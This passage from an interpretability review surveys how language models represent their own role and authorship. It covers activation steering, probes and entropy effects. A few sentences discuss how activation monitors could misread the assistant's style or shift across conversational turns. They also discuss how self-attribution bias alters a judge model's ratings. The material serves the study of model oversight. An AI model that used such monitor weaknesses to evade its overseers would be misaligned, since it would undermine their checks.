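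The researchers measured how far apart the three versions were in the residual stream. With D as the distance between two versions, they computed

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

A low value means that the user and system versions lie close together while the assistant version stands apart. In Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98. After the first layer, the ratio for the message text is 0.26. Li and colleagues also calculated the equivalent ratio for the user and system roles. They counted a model as marking its own role if, at some layer beyond the first third of the network, the assistant version was the one that stood apart in at least 80% of new texts. Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard.

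Li and colleagues also asked each model whether the model, the user or the system wrote the message. Seven models named themselves clearly more often for assistant messages than for other messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. All seven were among the 13 models that marked their own role. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be 0.004.

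Li and colleagues call this recognizing one's own messages, but it isn't self-recognition as Panickssery and colleagues define it. The researchers had written every description, so a model that claimed one was following the tag and was wrong about who wrote it. Ye and colleagues' results might lead one to expect the opposite, and both groups tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models claimed neutral text in the assistant's turn but not elsewhere. The findings are compatible if the tag has a modest effect that determines the model's answer only when style provides no evidence. But Li and colleagues' findings conflict with Ye and colleagues' stronger statement that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representations.

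To check whether the models use this mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, then gave the assistant version the user version's values along only those directions. The rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit made models claim user messages more often, but its effect varied widely, closing between 9% and 126% of the original gap.

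The models still reported the last number in a message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not simply damaged them. Edits along random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points, while the real edit changed it by at least 17, so the evidence is less convincing for some models than for others. The researchers never edited the role header, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a model just looks up the word "assistant" when someone asks.

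The mark also affected a task with no question about authorship. In a number-guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number, so the correct next move depended on whether the model had written that message. Some models could not play the game, but among those that passed a check fixed in advance, the edits changed the role the model took only in the predicted direction. This fits with self-attribution bias, where moving an action into the assistant's turn is enough to change how a model rates it.

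Formatting accounts for a surprisingly large share of the effect in some models. The chat format of Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed that block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered without reasoning, and the mark disappeared from all but nine of its 64 layers. With reasoning, the model still attributed 63% of assistant messages to itself. Hiding the two extra tokens in gpt-oss-20b's format had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 77% to 61%. Two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark even though their formats add nothing similar. "The assistant tag" therefore consists of more than one cue, and a small change to a chat format could change whether a model treats a message as its own.

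### Information that a model holds but does not use

Edits like these are necessary because a probe can be accurate without having found anything the model relies on. For example, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system and the user, and trained probes to predict from its activations which side it would follow. Three standard methods reached balanced accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the wording of the instructions and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so the weakest probe was barely more accurate.

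The three probes pointed in very different directions, and two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model toward obeying the system on four of the conflicts. Without steering, it did so in 13.2% of its coherent answers. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering along an average of four less accurate probes raised it to 53.0%. The steering results cover only one model and four conflicts, but they show that the most accurate probe doesn't always give the best direction for steering. Similarly, the direction a probe uses to detect CoTness in gpt-oss-20b may not be the one that later layers use.

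*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model represents a command as an instruction to carry out or as data, such as a line in a note that the user wants summarized. The study varied role and formatting independently across 1,440 prompts. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.924 even when the link between role and formatting was the reverse of that in the probe's training data. The score is the chance of ranking a random instruction above a random piece of data, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and similar features scored 0.508.

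The researchers then copied the component along this role direction from one prompt to another that required a different tool. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable there. At layers 18 to 22, copying the component changed 82% to 98% of choices, while copying everything else changed 4% to 7%.

Yu and colleagues note that both prompts were ordinary user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so they differed in the tool they required but not in their role. If exchanging the "role" component switches the tool, that component must also carry information about the tool, at least in the later layers. So the direction that best separates two roles in one set of prompts may encode other information as well.

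### Same speaker and other speaker

Role probes rely on each role having its own fixed direction. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that a model may also store information relative to whoever is speaking. They studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient". A four-sentence description of each character implied the trait without naming it.

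An ordinary probe looks for one direction per trait. Bogdan and Lindsey trained several sets of directions, which they call slots, and let the probe learn which slot to use for each character at each point in the text. With slot k's weights W_k and a routing weight α for character e, the prediction is

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_{e,k} W_kᵀh), where α_e = softmax(R_eᵀh)

Softmax again turns a list of scores into probabilities, and R_e holds the learned routing weights. The probe can give "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" separate slots if the model represents them in different directions. One slot did hold the current character's trait and another the previous character's, and the two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11).

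Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the test with conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing a character. A further slot appeared, which held characters that the current speaker had described in earlier turns, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. Another slot may have held characters from the opposite role, mixed with information about the first character in the conversation. No slot belonged permanently to either role.

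The turns alternated strictly, so a slot for "an even number of turns ago" would look the same as one for "the same role". Lists of characters from the user alone did not produce the pattern, which counts against the turn-counting explanation. The evidence is still modest, because using five slots instead of three raised the probe's accuracy in conversations only from 53.9% to 56.8%, the extra slots differed between model families, and the clean structure broke down when a turn described several characters.

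When the assistant described itself in one turn ("I wake at dawn without alarms") and the user described themselves in another, the model stored these traits in the same slots as those of invented characters. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B didn't represent self-descriptions differently either. A model can apparently track which side of the conversation mentioned something without having a separate place for facts about itself.

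It is also unclear whether models use the same-role slot. Bogdan and Lindsey edited activations in lists of characters to test whether the model uses the current and previous slots, but they did not run this test on the same-role slot. The model used its record of the previous character to answer which character came after Alice. Editing that record had virtually no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, even though the record contained the answer.

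A different kind of experiment also suggests that models represent some information relative to whoever is speaking. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks how a model internally represents which statements are factual during a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the representation flipped back and forth as the model voiced each side. The paper attributes this to role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows. A monitor that read one fixed direction throughout such a conversation could give opposite readings for the same statement, depending on whose turn it was.

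## A direction for self-authorship in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Li and colleagues' edits concern the assistant's role, not actual authorship. Earlier, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) were the first to isolate and edit a direction that responds to text the model actually generated. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery who led the 2024 study of news summaries.) The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

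The researchers wanted to know whether the model recognizes its own writing style, which they call "true" self-recognition, or can only tell two sets of texts apart.

### How well the model recognizes its text

The study used the news datasets XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, the Dolly dataset, and the continuation task of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Dolly contains human answers to written instructions, and the researchers took summaries of Wikipedia articles and similar tasks from it. When they asked the model about a text's authorship, they also showed it the article or opening and the instructions the text's author had received.

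In the paired format, the model picked its own text over a human's in all four datasets, and over other models' texts in every dataset except SAD. It did so partly by using length as a cue, since Llama's texts were longer than the human ones in every dataset but Dolly, and often longer than those of other models. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore cut every text, including the shortest, to the same number of characters, so that neither length nor completeness could serve as a cue.

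After trimming, the model could still distinguish its text from human text, though usually less accurately. It largely or entirely lost the ability to distinguish its text from other chat models' text. On Dolly, where the human answers were longer, trimming raised its accuracy against humans, because the difference in length had been leading it to choose the wrong text.

The base model failed this test. Length also affected its judgments of the untrimmed news summaries, but it treated a longer text as a sign of another author, even though its own summaries were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned during post-training how long its answers tend to be. If so, its use of length was a crude form of self-knowledge and not a confound. But the length result also fits another explanation. A chat model may have learned that people prefer longer answers, and Davidson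 and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes pick the better answer as their own.

The individual format gave lower scores. The table shows how often each model distinguished its own text from the human version. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% |

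The chat model beat chance on every dataset except Dolly, where the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.36). The scoring was generous, because a trial counted as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human text. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 30% for its own text and 20% for the human text would answer "No" both times, but the trial would count as correct.

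This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls self-recognition contested because Ackerman and Panickssery found it above chance, while Bai and colleagues did not. But Bai and colleagues scored the models' actual answers and had them distinguish their own texts from those of rival models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also did poorly at that comparison once the texts were equal in length.

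The model also seems to have relied on more than wording. When the researchers left out the article and the instructions, accuracy on XSUM's one-sentence summaries fell from 61.0% to 40.6%, significantly below chance, so the model was more likely to take the human summaries for its own than the ones it had written. Accuracy on CNN/DailyMail fell to 53.2%, no longer clearly above chance. Accuracy on the SAD continuations, which run to about 400 tokens, stayed at 65.6%, and it was 62.3% on a new set of answers to Quora questions. Short summaries apparently contain too little style to recognize, but a model that can see the article can also consider which facts it would have chosen.

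### Did the model use perplexity?

Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human alternative in 80% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs, 54% of the XSUM pairs, 64% of the Dolly pairs and 99% of the SAD pairs. Always choosing the text with lower perplexity would therefore have identified Llama's own text almost perfectly on SAD.

To check whether the model relied on perplexity, Ackerman and Panickssery divided the perplexity of its own text by that of the other text and correlated this ratio with how strongly the model favored its own text. Reliance on perplexity would produce a clearly negative correlation. Against human text, the correlations were 0.04, −0.01, 0.06 and −0.04. Across all comparisons, including those with other models, they never exceeded 0.16 and were usually positive. The researchers conclude that perplexity did not drive the model's explicit judgments, although it would have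 been a useful clue.

Their conclusion may depend on how they calculated perplexity. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared summaries by Llama-3.1-8B with human summaries of the same BBC articles. They measured the chance that perplexity ranks a random summary by the model as more predictable than a random human one (50% is guessing). This was 99.2% when they calculated perplexity with the prompt and article in context, but 47.9% with only the summary.

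XSUM also consists of BBC articles, and the 54% that Ackerman and Panickssery report for it is much closer to the result without the article. They do not specify whether they computed perplexity with the article as context. If they left it out, the weak correlations don't rule out that the model used how surprising a summary is *given the article* in its prompt, which is a better version of the same clue.

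Other evidence suggests that explicit judgments about authorship don't simply follow how predictable a text is. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) found that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct predicts each next word of famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, with high confidence, yet almost never claims to have written them. Asvin G. and Lindsey also report that models explicitly detect inserted text through a different mechanism from the one that makes their output less certain. A model could therefore react to surprising text without using that surprise in its answer.

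### Building the vector

To find the direction, Ackerman and Panickssery began with 734 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a human for the same task, on which the model had answered confidently and correctly. They asked the model about these texts again in multiple-choice questions, with options such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me", varying the wording and making each letter stand for the model equally often. Llama answered about 68% of these questions correctly, and the researchers kept the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.

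They then recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens of each prompt. By this point the model has read both the text and the question and is about to answer. For each layer l and token position, they averaged the difference between the two kinds of text and scaled the result to length one:

d_l = (1/290) Σ_i [h_l(own text i) − h_l(human text i)]

v_l = d_l / ‖d_l‖

This difference could still contain things that have nothing to do with authorship, such as a leaning toward one answer letter. The researchers therefore constructed a nuisance direction n_l, also of length one, from simple prompts that told the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words like "My" as opposed to "He" or "Someone". They removed whatever part of v_l lay along it:

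u_l = v_l − (v_l·n_l) n_l

The result, u_l, is the self-authorship vector. The most promising version came from layer 16, halfway through the network, taken at the token just before the answer. The researchers translated it into words with the Tuned Lens, a method that estimates which tokens an intermediate activation makes more likely. The positive direction gave tokens such as "my", "I" and "match", and the negative direction gave "their", "different" and "other".

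Vectors from different datasets were similar. Those from the three summary datasets had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with one another and about 0.5 with the vector from SAD. Two random directions in a network of this size would have a cosine similarity near 0, so 0.5 is a substantial overlap. But a good part of each vector evidently depends on the kind of text used to construct it.

### Steering the model's answer

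Ackerman and Panickssery first added multiples of the vector to the residual stream while the model produced its answer. At layers 14 to 16, with multipliers between 3 and 6, the model answered that it had written every text, including those by others. When they subtracted the vector instead, it answered that it had written none of them. Steering in early layers had little effect or damaged the output, and steering quickly became less effective after layer 16.

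Stronger steering sometimes worked less well. In one test set, the unsteered model labeled about 35% of the human texts as its own. Weaker steering raised this to 100%, but steering at layer 16 with a multiplier of 10 raised it to only about 80%. The overall pattern was the same on texts not used to build the vector, including the Quora answers, from which the researchers had excluded words like "I".

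Steering also worked when the model answered freely. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist, but with positive steering it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" In another test, the text was a reply in the model's typical style that described its author as a large language model. Without steering, the model answered that it had probably written the reply, but with negative steering it attributed the reply to someone else and gave the overly formal tone as the reason.

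The effect extended beyond authorship. With positive steering, the model agreed that it was Optimus Prime, a robot built by Tesla. When the researchers asked for an example of an AI assistant, the steered model described one named Samantha that assists "me (a human)". These answers are hard to explain if the vector represents the Assistant character, since the steered model was no longer speaking as an assistant. The vector may instead push the model toward the first person, regardless of which character is speaking.

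### Removing the vector

To test whether the model normally uses the vector, Ackerman and Panickssery projected it out at layer 16. The share of texts the model claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30% in three datasets. Removing the vector at later layers had no effect. Removing it also did not change the base model's answers or the chat model's answers on unrelated tasks.

The researchers conclude that the chat model relies on the vector to recognize its own writing. But projecting the vector out made the model claim fewer human texts as well as fewer of its own, and a model can claim fewer texts without getting worse at telling the two apart. Suppose the component along the vector averages 2.2 for the model's own texts and 1.8 for human texts, and the model claims a text whenever the component exceeds 2. Projecting the vector out sets the component to 0 for every text,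 so the model denies writing any of them. Most of that change comes from lowering the shared average of 2, rather than from removing the difference of 0.4 between its own texts and human texts.

A better test would set every text's component along this direction to the average, which would remove the difference between authors without pushing the model toward denial. If the model then claimed human texts as often as its own, that would show it had depended on this direction to tell them apart. The published experiment doesn't show whether the direction carries evidence about authorship or mostly controls how willing the model is to claim any text.

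When the researchers asked which model Meta had developed, with "I am" as one option, removing the vector did not change the model's correct answer, but negative steering did. This example suggests that the vector has a limited role, since the model evidently doesn't need it to identify itself.

### Coloring a text

In the third intervention, Ackerman and Panickssery added the layer-16 vector to every token of the text under evaluation, at every layer, but not to the token where the model outputs its answer. They call this "coloring". It worked in both directions, making the model classify human texts as its own and its own texts as someone else's.

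Coloring also worked when the model chose between two texts, which is probably the best evidence in the study. The model answers "1" or "2", neither of which means "me", so a general tendency to claim authorship would not favor either text. But its choice depended on which text the researchers had colored, so the edit must have changed how the model treated that particular text.

The vector might have marked the text as the model's own, but it might also have made the text seem friendlier, better written or more like a chatbot's. Adding it at every token and layer also creates a far stronger signal than the model normally encounters. When the researchers removed the vector from the tokens of ordinary texts, the effect was small. The model became less confident in the correct answer in 55.6% of individual trials on SAD and 58.1% on the Quora answers, where chance would give 50%. In paired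 trials, the figures were 52.9% on SAD, which could be chance, and 55.9% on the Quora answers.

### How specific is the effect?

A vector that made the model say "yes" to everything would also make it claim to have written every text. To check for this, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model while it answered yes-or-no questions about people's names. Positive steering at layer 16 had no effect, but strong negative steering had a modest one, and steering at earlier layers had scattered effects. They propose that the vector distinguishes "self" from "not self", and that its negative direction therefore overlaps with negation in general.

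They also tried a series of one-off prompts that set the vector's possible meanings against each other:

- The researchers stated that someone else had written a text and asked whether the model agreed. Unsteered, it agreed, but with positive steering it said no, and so claimed the text. Here claiming authorship won over agreeing. However, steering could not overcome the model's habit of choosing "A" when "Yes" was option A.
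- Asked for the Roman numeral for five, with I and V as options, the positively steered model still correctly chose V, so it wasn't just drawn to the word "I".
- With negative steering, the model gave V as the Roman numeral for one, and "Mn" instead of "Me" as the abbreviation for Maine. It seemed to avoid words for itself even when they had nothing to do with it.
- When the options for the numeral for one were "A) V" and "B) I", positive steering made the model choose A, which was wrong. The vector had kept some preference for that letter despite the removal of the nuisance direction.
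- At very high multipliers, positive steering produced nonsense full of the word "good", including a long repetition of "I am good". The researchers take this to mean that "good" is part of what the vector represents.

The last result fits the suspicion from Davidson and colleagues' work that models associate "mine" with "best". If the vector combines authorship with approval, some of its effect on authorship answers may come from approval.

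These controls vary the task but not the direction. The study doesn't report steering along random directions of the same length, a check that Li and colleagues ran on their own edits. A random direction is unlikely to make a model claim to have written every text and, with its sign reversed, deny having written any. But without this comparison, the smaller effects are harder to judge, especially those of removing the vector from the text.

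### From perception to decision

Ackerman and Panickssery also tracked where in the network the vector becomes active. While the model reads a text, its activations match the vector most closely at layers 4 to 6, and the match is closer for text the model wrote. The same pattern appears in the base model and when the prompt contains no question about authorship. They interpret it as perception, meaning that the model detects certain features of the text.

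Around layer 16, the pattern changes, and the vector becomes strongly active at the assistant tag and at the token where the model gives its answer. Between layers 14 and 16, its activation at the answer token becomes highly correlated with whether the model answers that it wrote the text. This correlation is missing in the base model, and in the chat model when the prompt has no role tags. The researchers think the chat model has by then turned what it detected in the text into a decision about whether it wrote it, and that later layers combine this decision with the list of options to choose a letter. This would explain why removing the vector after layer 16 has no effect.

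The account is plausible, but the evidence linking its two stages is weak. Each layer has its own vector, so the direction active at layers 4 to 6 is not the one that steers the answer at layer 16. The layer-16 vector matches the text's activations mainly in the upper half of the network, and the match is diffuse. Coloring changes all layers at once, so it can't show where the model picks up the information either.

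The vector's activation during reading was also only weakly related to who wrote the text and to how the model answered. Averaged over layers and tokens, the layer-16 vector was more active on the model's own texts than on human ones, by 0.0054 on SAD and 0.0061 on the Quora answers. The chat model was somewhat more likely to claim its own texts when they activated the vector more, with correlations of 0.108 on SAD and 0.154 on Quora. Likewise, it was somewhat less likely to deny writing human texts when they activated the vector more, with correlations of −0.125 and −0.141.

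These correlations are statistically significant, but squaring them shows that activation accounts for only 1% to 2.5% of the variation in the model's answers. The vector therefore predicts the answer only weakly while the model reads the text. It is closely related to the answer just before the model gives it, when a close relationship is least surprising.

### Authorship, style or a decision to claim

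The layer-16 vector might mean "I wrote this", "this sounds like a chat assistant", or just "claim it". The way the researchers constructed it cannot separate these meanings. In all 290 pairs, the model had written one text, which was in its own style and which it claimed, and a human had written the other, which it denied. The actual author, the style and the answer always went together. They come apart in other cases, for which the three meanings predict different activations:

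| Text | Model's answer | "I wrote this" | "Sounds like a chat assistant" | "Claim it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | claims it | high | high | high |
| A human's | denies it | low | low | low |
| Its own | denies it | high | high | low |
| A human's | claims it | low | low | high |
| Another chat model's | denies it | low | high | low |

The researchers built the vector only from the cases in the top two rows. They could have used the model's mistakes to fill the next two rows, but they discarded every pair in which it misjudged a text.

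The texts that most strongly activate the vector support the style interpretation, at least for its activity during reading. They are cheerful and conversational, such as advice on regaining control of one's life, encouragement to donate socks, and a chat about treating oneself at Chanel. The lowest-ranking texts include angry posts and a dense description of computing research. Ackerman and Panickssery note that the highest-ranking texts resemble what post-training teaches a model to produce, and the lowest-ranking ones resemble what it teaches a model to avoid. Several of the angry posts use "I" often, and a passage about the psychology of the "self-reference effect" also ranks near the bottom, so the vector doesn't simply respond to first-person words or to the self as a topic.

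Style would also explain why the base model shows the same early activation and why the chat model can't tell its own text from that of other chat models. The researchers chose human text for comparison because chat models' outputs are so alike, but as a result, their method did not require the vector to represent Llama in particular.

The effects on the answer fit better with a decision to claim a text. Steering works only in the few layers just before the model reaches an answer, and removing the vector also makes the model claim human texts less often. The paired coloring experiment and the words "my" and "I" in the Tuned Lens readout are the main evidence that the vector represents something closer to "I wrote this". The vector most likely represents a decision about whether something belongs to the model, based partly on how much a text sounds like a chat assistant. The experiments do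 not show that it tracks who actually wrote the text.

Ackerman and Panickssery suggest monitoring the vector as a warning sign that a model is distinguishing its own words from a human's, but such a monitor may respond to assistant style instead. Using the vector to make a judge model deny writing a text may not change how highly it rates that text.

### Evidence from other models

Ackerman and Panickssery expect their findings to hold for larger models and other model families. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized its own Dolly answers better than Llama recognized its own, but this result covers only behavior, because outsiders can't edit Claude's activations. The evidence about internal representations in other models is indirect.

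Ardoin and colleagues looked for a similar signal in four small models from the Llama and Ministral families. They had each model summarize thousands of BBC articles, averaged its activations over each summary, and trained a linear classifier to separate these summaries from human-written ones. Without the article or the prompt, the classifier ranked a random summary by the model above a random human one at least 98.6% of the time. It worked about equally well at almost every layer after the first, and classifiers trained on one area of news also worked on others.

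These results make it very likely that activations contain far more information than explicit answers do. On BBC summaries without the article, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's judgments were worse than chance. However, the classifier learned from labeled examples and only had to distinguish the model's texts from human writing, so it may have detected machine-written text in general. Ardoin and colleagues confirm that the two kinds of text are easy to separate using the activations of several models, but they do not show that the models use this separation or that it is specific to their own writing.

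In the closest thing to a replication, G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same kind of question about one-sentence summaries. The larger model did much better, giving an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. According to G., it can also tell its text from that of other models with very high accuracy, which the 8-billion-parameter model could not do. But it gave about as high a probability to having written its base model's summaries as to having written its own, as though the question were whether it *could* have written them.

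G. steered along a direction related to output entropy instead of rebuilding the self-authorship vector. Steering all tokens toward low entropy in layers 0 to 28 of 80 raised the probability that the model claimed authorship to about 0.99, both for its own summaries and for human ones. Steering toward high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. A direction found without reference to authorship thus controlled the model's claims almost as well as the self-authorship vector does in the smaller model. Steering that makes a model claim or deny every text is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents authorship.

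The self-authorship vector and the entropy direction had different effects when applied only to the text being evaluated. In the 8-billion-parameter model, coloring a text with the self-authorship vector could make the model more or less likely to identify it as its own. In the larger model, steering the summary's tokens either way along the entropy direction made the model label its own summaries as someone else's, and never made it label a human summary as its own. Most of the entropy direction's effect came from the tokens before the summary. Steering only those tokens toward low entropy raised the probability of the model labeling a human summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. The comparison involves different models and only 40 summaries in the larger one, but it suggests that the self-authorship vector differs from the entropy direction more in coloring texts than in steering answers.

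## Why models are more certain when reading their own text

G. steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's authorship claims using an entropy direction from a project with Jack Lindsey. Much of that project studied models without asking them about authorship. The first half of *From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Lindsey, shows that a post-trained model is more certain about the next token when it wrote the preceding text. They call this implicit recognition because it appears in the model's predictions rather than in its answers.

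### The entropy gap

Researchers had five post-trained models hold conversations on 30 open-ended topics, with a small Qwen model playing the user, and calculated the output entropy at every token. All five models were more certain during the assistant's turns than during the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the researchers compared the model's own chat answers with text from C4, a large collection of web text, presented without chat formatting. The median entropy was 0.02 nats on the model's own answers and 1.74 nats on the web text.

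The median for the model's own answers is equivalent to a choice among 1.02 equally likely tokens, and the other median to a choice among 5.7. At a typical point in its own answer, the model therefore assigns almost all the probability to one token.

The paper reports that entropy is three to four times lower overall on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. Neither this figure nor the two medians isolates the effect of authorship, because the chat answers also differ from the web pages in style, subject and formatting, and the user's messages came from a much smaller model.

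### Separating authorship from role

In a more controlled test, the researchers collected answers to 20 questions, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?", from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Llama then read every answer in three formats: as an assistant message, as a user message and as plain text without chat formatting. It had the lowest entropy on its own answers in all three. Role also had an effect, since placing an answer in the assistant's turn lowered the entropy further and widened the gap between Llama's answers and the others.

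To check whether Llama simply writes more predictable prose than the other models, Asvin G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's prose were just easier to predict, the other models should also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. The probability that all five models would have their lowest entropy on their own answers by chance is about 1 in 3,000, assuming that each model was equally likely to have it on any of the five sets of answers and that the models were independent.

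In the controlled comparison, models with around 70 billion parameters had average entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on those of other models. This gap is much smaller than the 1.72-nat difference between the medians for chat and web text. Most of that larger difference probably comes from formatting and the predictable style that chat models share.

*The Price of Format* confirms that formatting matters even when authorship doesn't change. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five smaller chat models the same instructions with and without the full chat format. The format lowered output entropy, especially early in the answer, and usually made answers more alike. When they requested 1,024 random news items with the chat format, the topics were overwhelmingly scientific. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones made little difference, and even the plain words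 "user" and "assistant" reduced variety. The effect of the assistant's role therefore doesn't depend on the special tokens alone.

The third control was Llama's base model, which read the same answers. Its entropy was nearly the same whoever had written them, and formatting had only a modest effect. This shows that the post-trained Llama's answers are not inherently easier to predict. The base model had written none of these answers, so the researchers used a different model to test separately how a base model reacts to its own text.

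### Model size and training stage

The effect grows with model size. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested 11 chat models in four size classes and compared each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on answers from the five models in the previous test. Models with around 2 billion parameters were no more certain on their own text, and their entropy on it was sometimes slightly higher. In larger models, entropy was lower on their own text, and the difference grew with each size class, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. Authorship alone therefore can't explain the paper's general figure of three to four times across sizes, because the smallest models show no authorship effect.

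The comparison texts always came from larger models, which makes the small models' result harder to interpret. A model with 2 billion parameters probably writes less orderly answers than one with 70 billion, and orderly text is easier to predict. A small model might therefore have some advantage on its own text, but one that is canceled out because the larger models' text is easier to predict. Having the small models read one another's answers would test this.

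To find out when the effect appears during training, the researchers used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages that follow the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass a check, such as whether the solution to a math problem is correct.

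The table shows how entropy on each checkpoint's own text compared with its average entropy on text by other models.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| After preference optimization | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Gap widens | Gap widens, more than in the assistant's turn |

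Here the base model showed no gap in certainty even though it read its own text. Supervised fine-tuning created the gap only in formats that included the assistant's tag, preference optimization extended it to the other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

Surprisingly, the effect appears before reinforcement learning, the only one of the three stages that trains the model on its own output. Other models wrote much of the data for preference optimization. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs consist of a preferred answer by Qwen3-32B and a rejected one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on another model's text therefore helped make OLMo more certain when reading its own.

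Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a feedback loop could explain this, though they do not claim to have a full account. In this loop, training on assistant turns makes the model more confident in those turns. Its answers then contain fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability, and a context with few such tokens makes its next predictions more confident still.

The ranking of the training stages in OLMo-3 may not hold for other models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how much each stage narrowed the predictions of the earlier OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories. They used the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy. In the model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference optimization reduced it by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion parameters, preference optimization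 had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. These figures measure overall certainty, not the gap in certainty between a model's own text and other text, but they show that each stage's contribution can vary even within one model family.

### How surprise changes entropy

The network might simply lower its output entropy when tokens keep arriving roughly as it predicted, which requires no concept of authorship.

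Asvin G. and Lindsey first looked for this mechanism in the Llama base model by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures it chooses likely tokens more often, so the text contains fewer unlikely tokens than the model's entropy implies. As the model wrote, its entropy stayed about level at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

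They then isolated the effect of a single token. They took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, and appended one token from a chosen rank in that prediction. With S as the surprise of the appended token and H′ as the entropy of the next prediction, the change was roughly linear:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the *relative excess surprise*. It is zero when the token's surprise equals its expected value under the model's predictions. The slope a measures how strongly the entropy changes with excess surprise, and the intercept β is the relative change in entropy when excess surprise is zero.

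The researchers fitted this line in three settings: the chat model about to answer 20 questions, the chat model reading 50 web passages without chat formatting, and the base model reading 50 web passages. The slope was similar in all three. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy dropped even after a token no more surprising than expected.

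The following example is illustrative and uses invented values, with a = 0.3 and a starting entropy of 1 nat.

| Appended token | Surprise S | New entropy on web text (β = 0) | New entropy in chat (β = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 0.2 nats | 0.76 nats | 0.36 nats |
| As surprising as expected | 1 nat | 1 nat | 0.6 nats |
| Unlikely | 3 nats | 1.6 nats | 1.2 nats |

Multiplying the equation by H makes it easier to interpret:

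H′ ≈ (1 − a + β)H + aS

When β is zero, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the latest surprise. Over many tokens, this makes the entropy a running average of recent surprise. The formula also accounts for the temperature results. When a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the entropy should stay level. At a low temperature, the average surprise is lower than the entropy, so the entropy falls.

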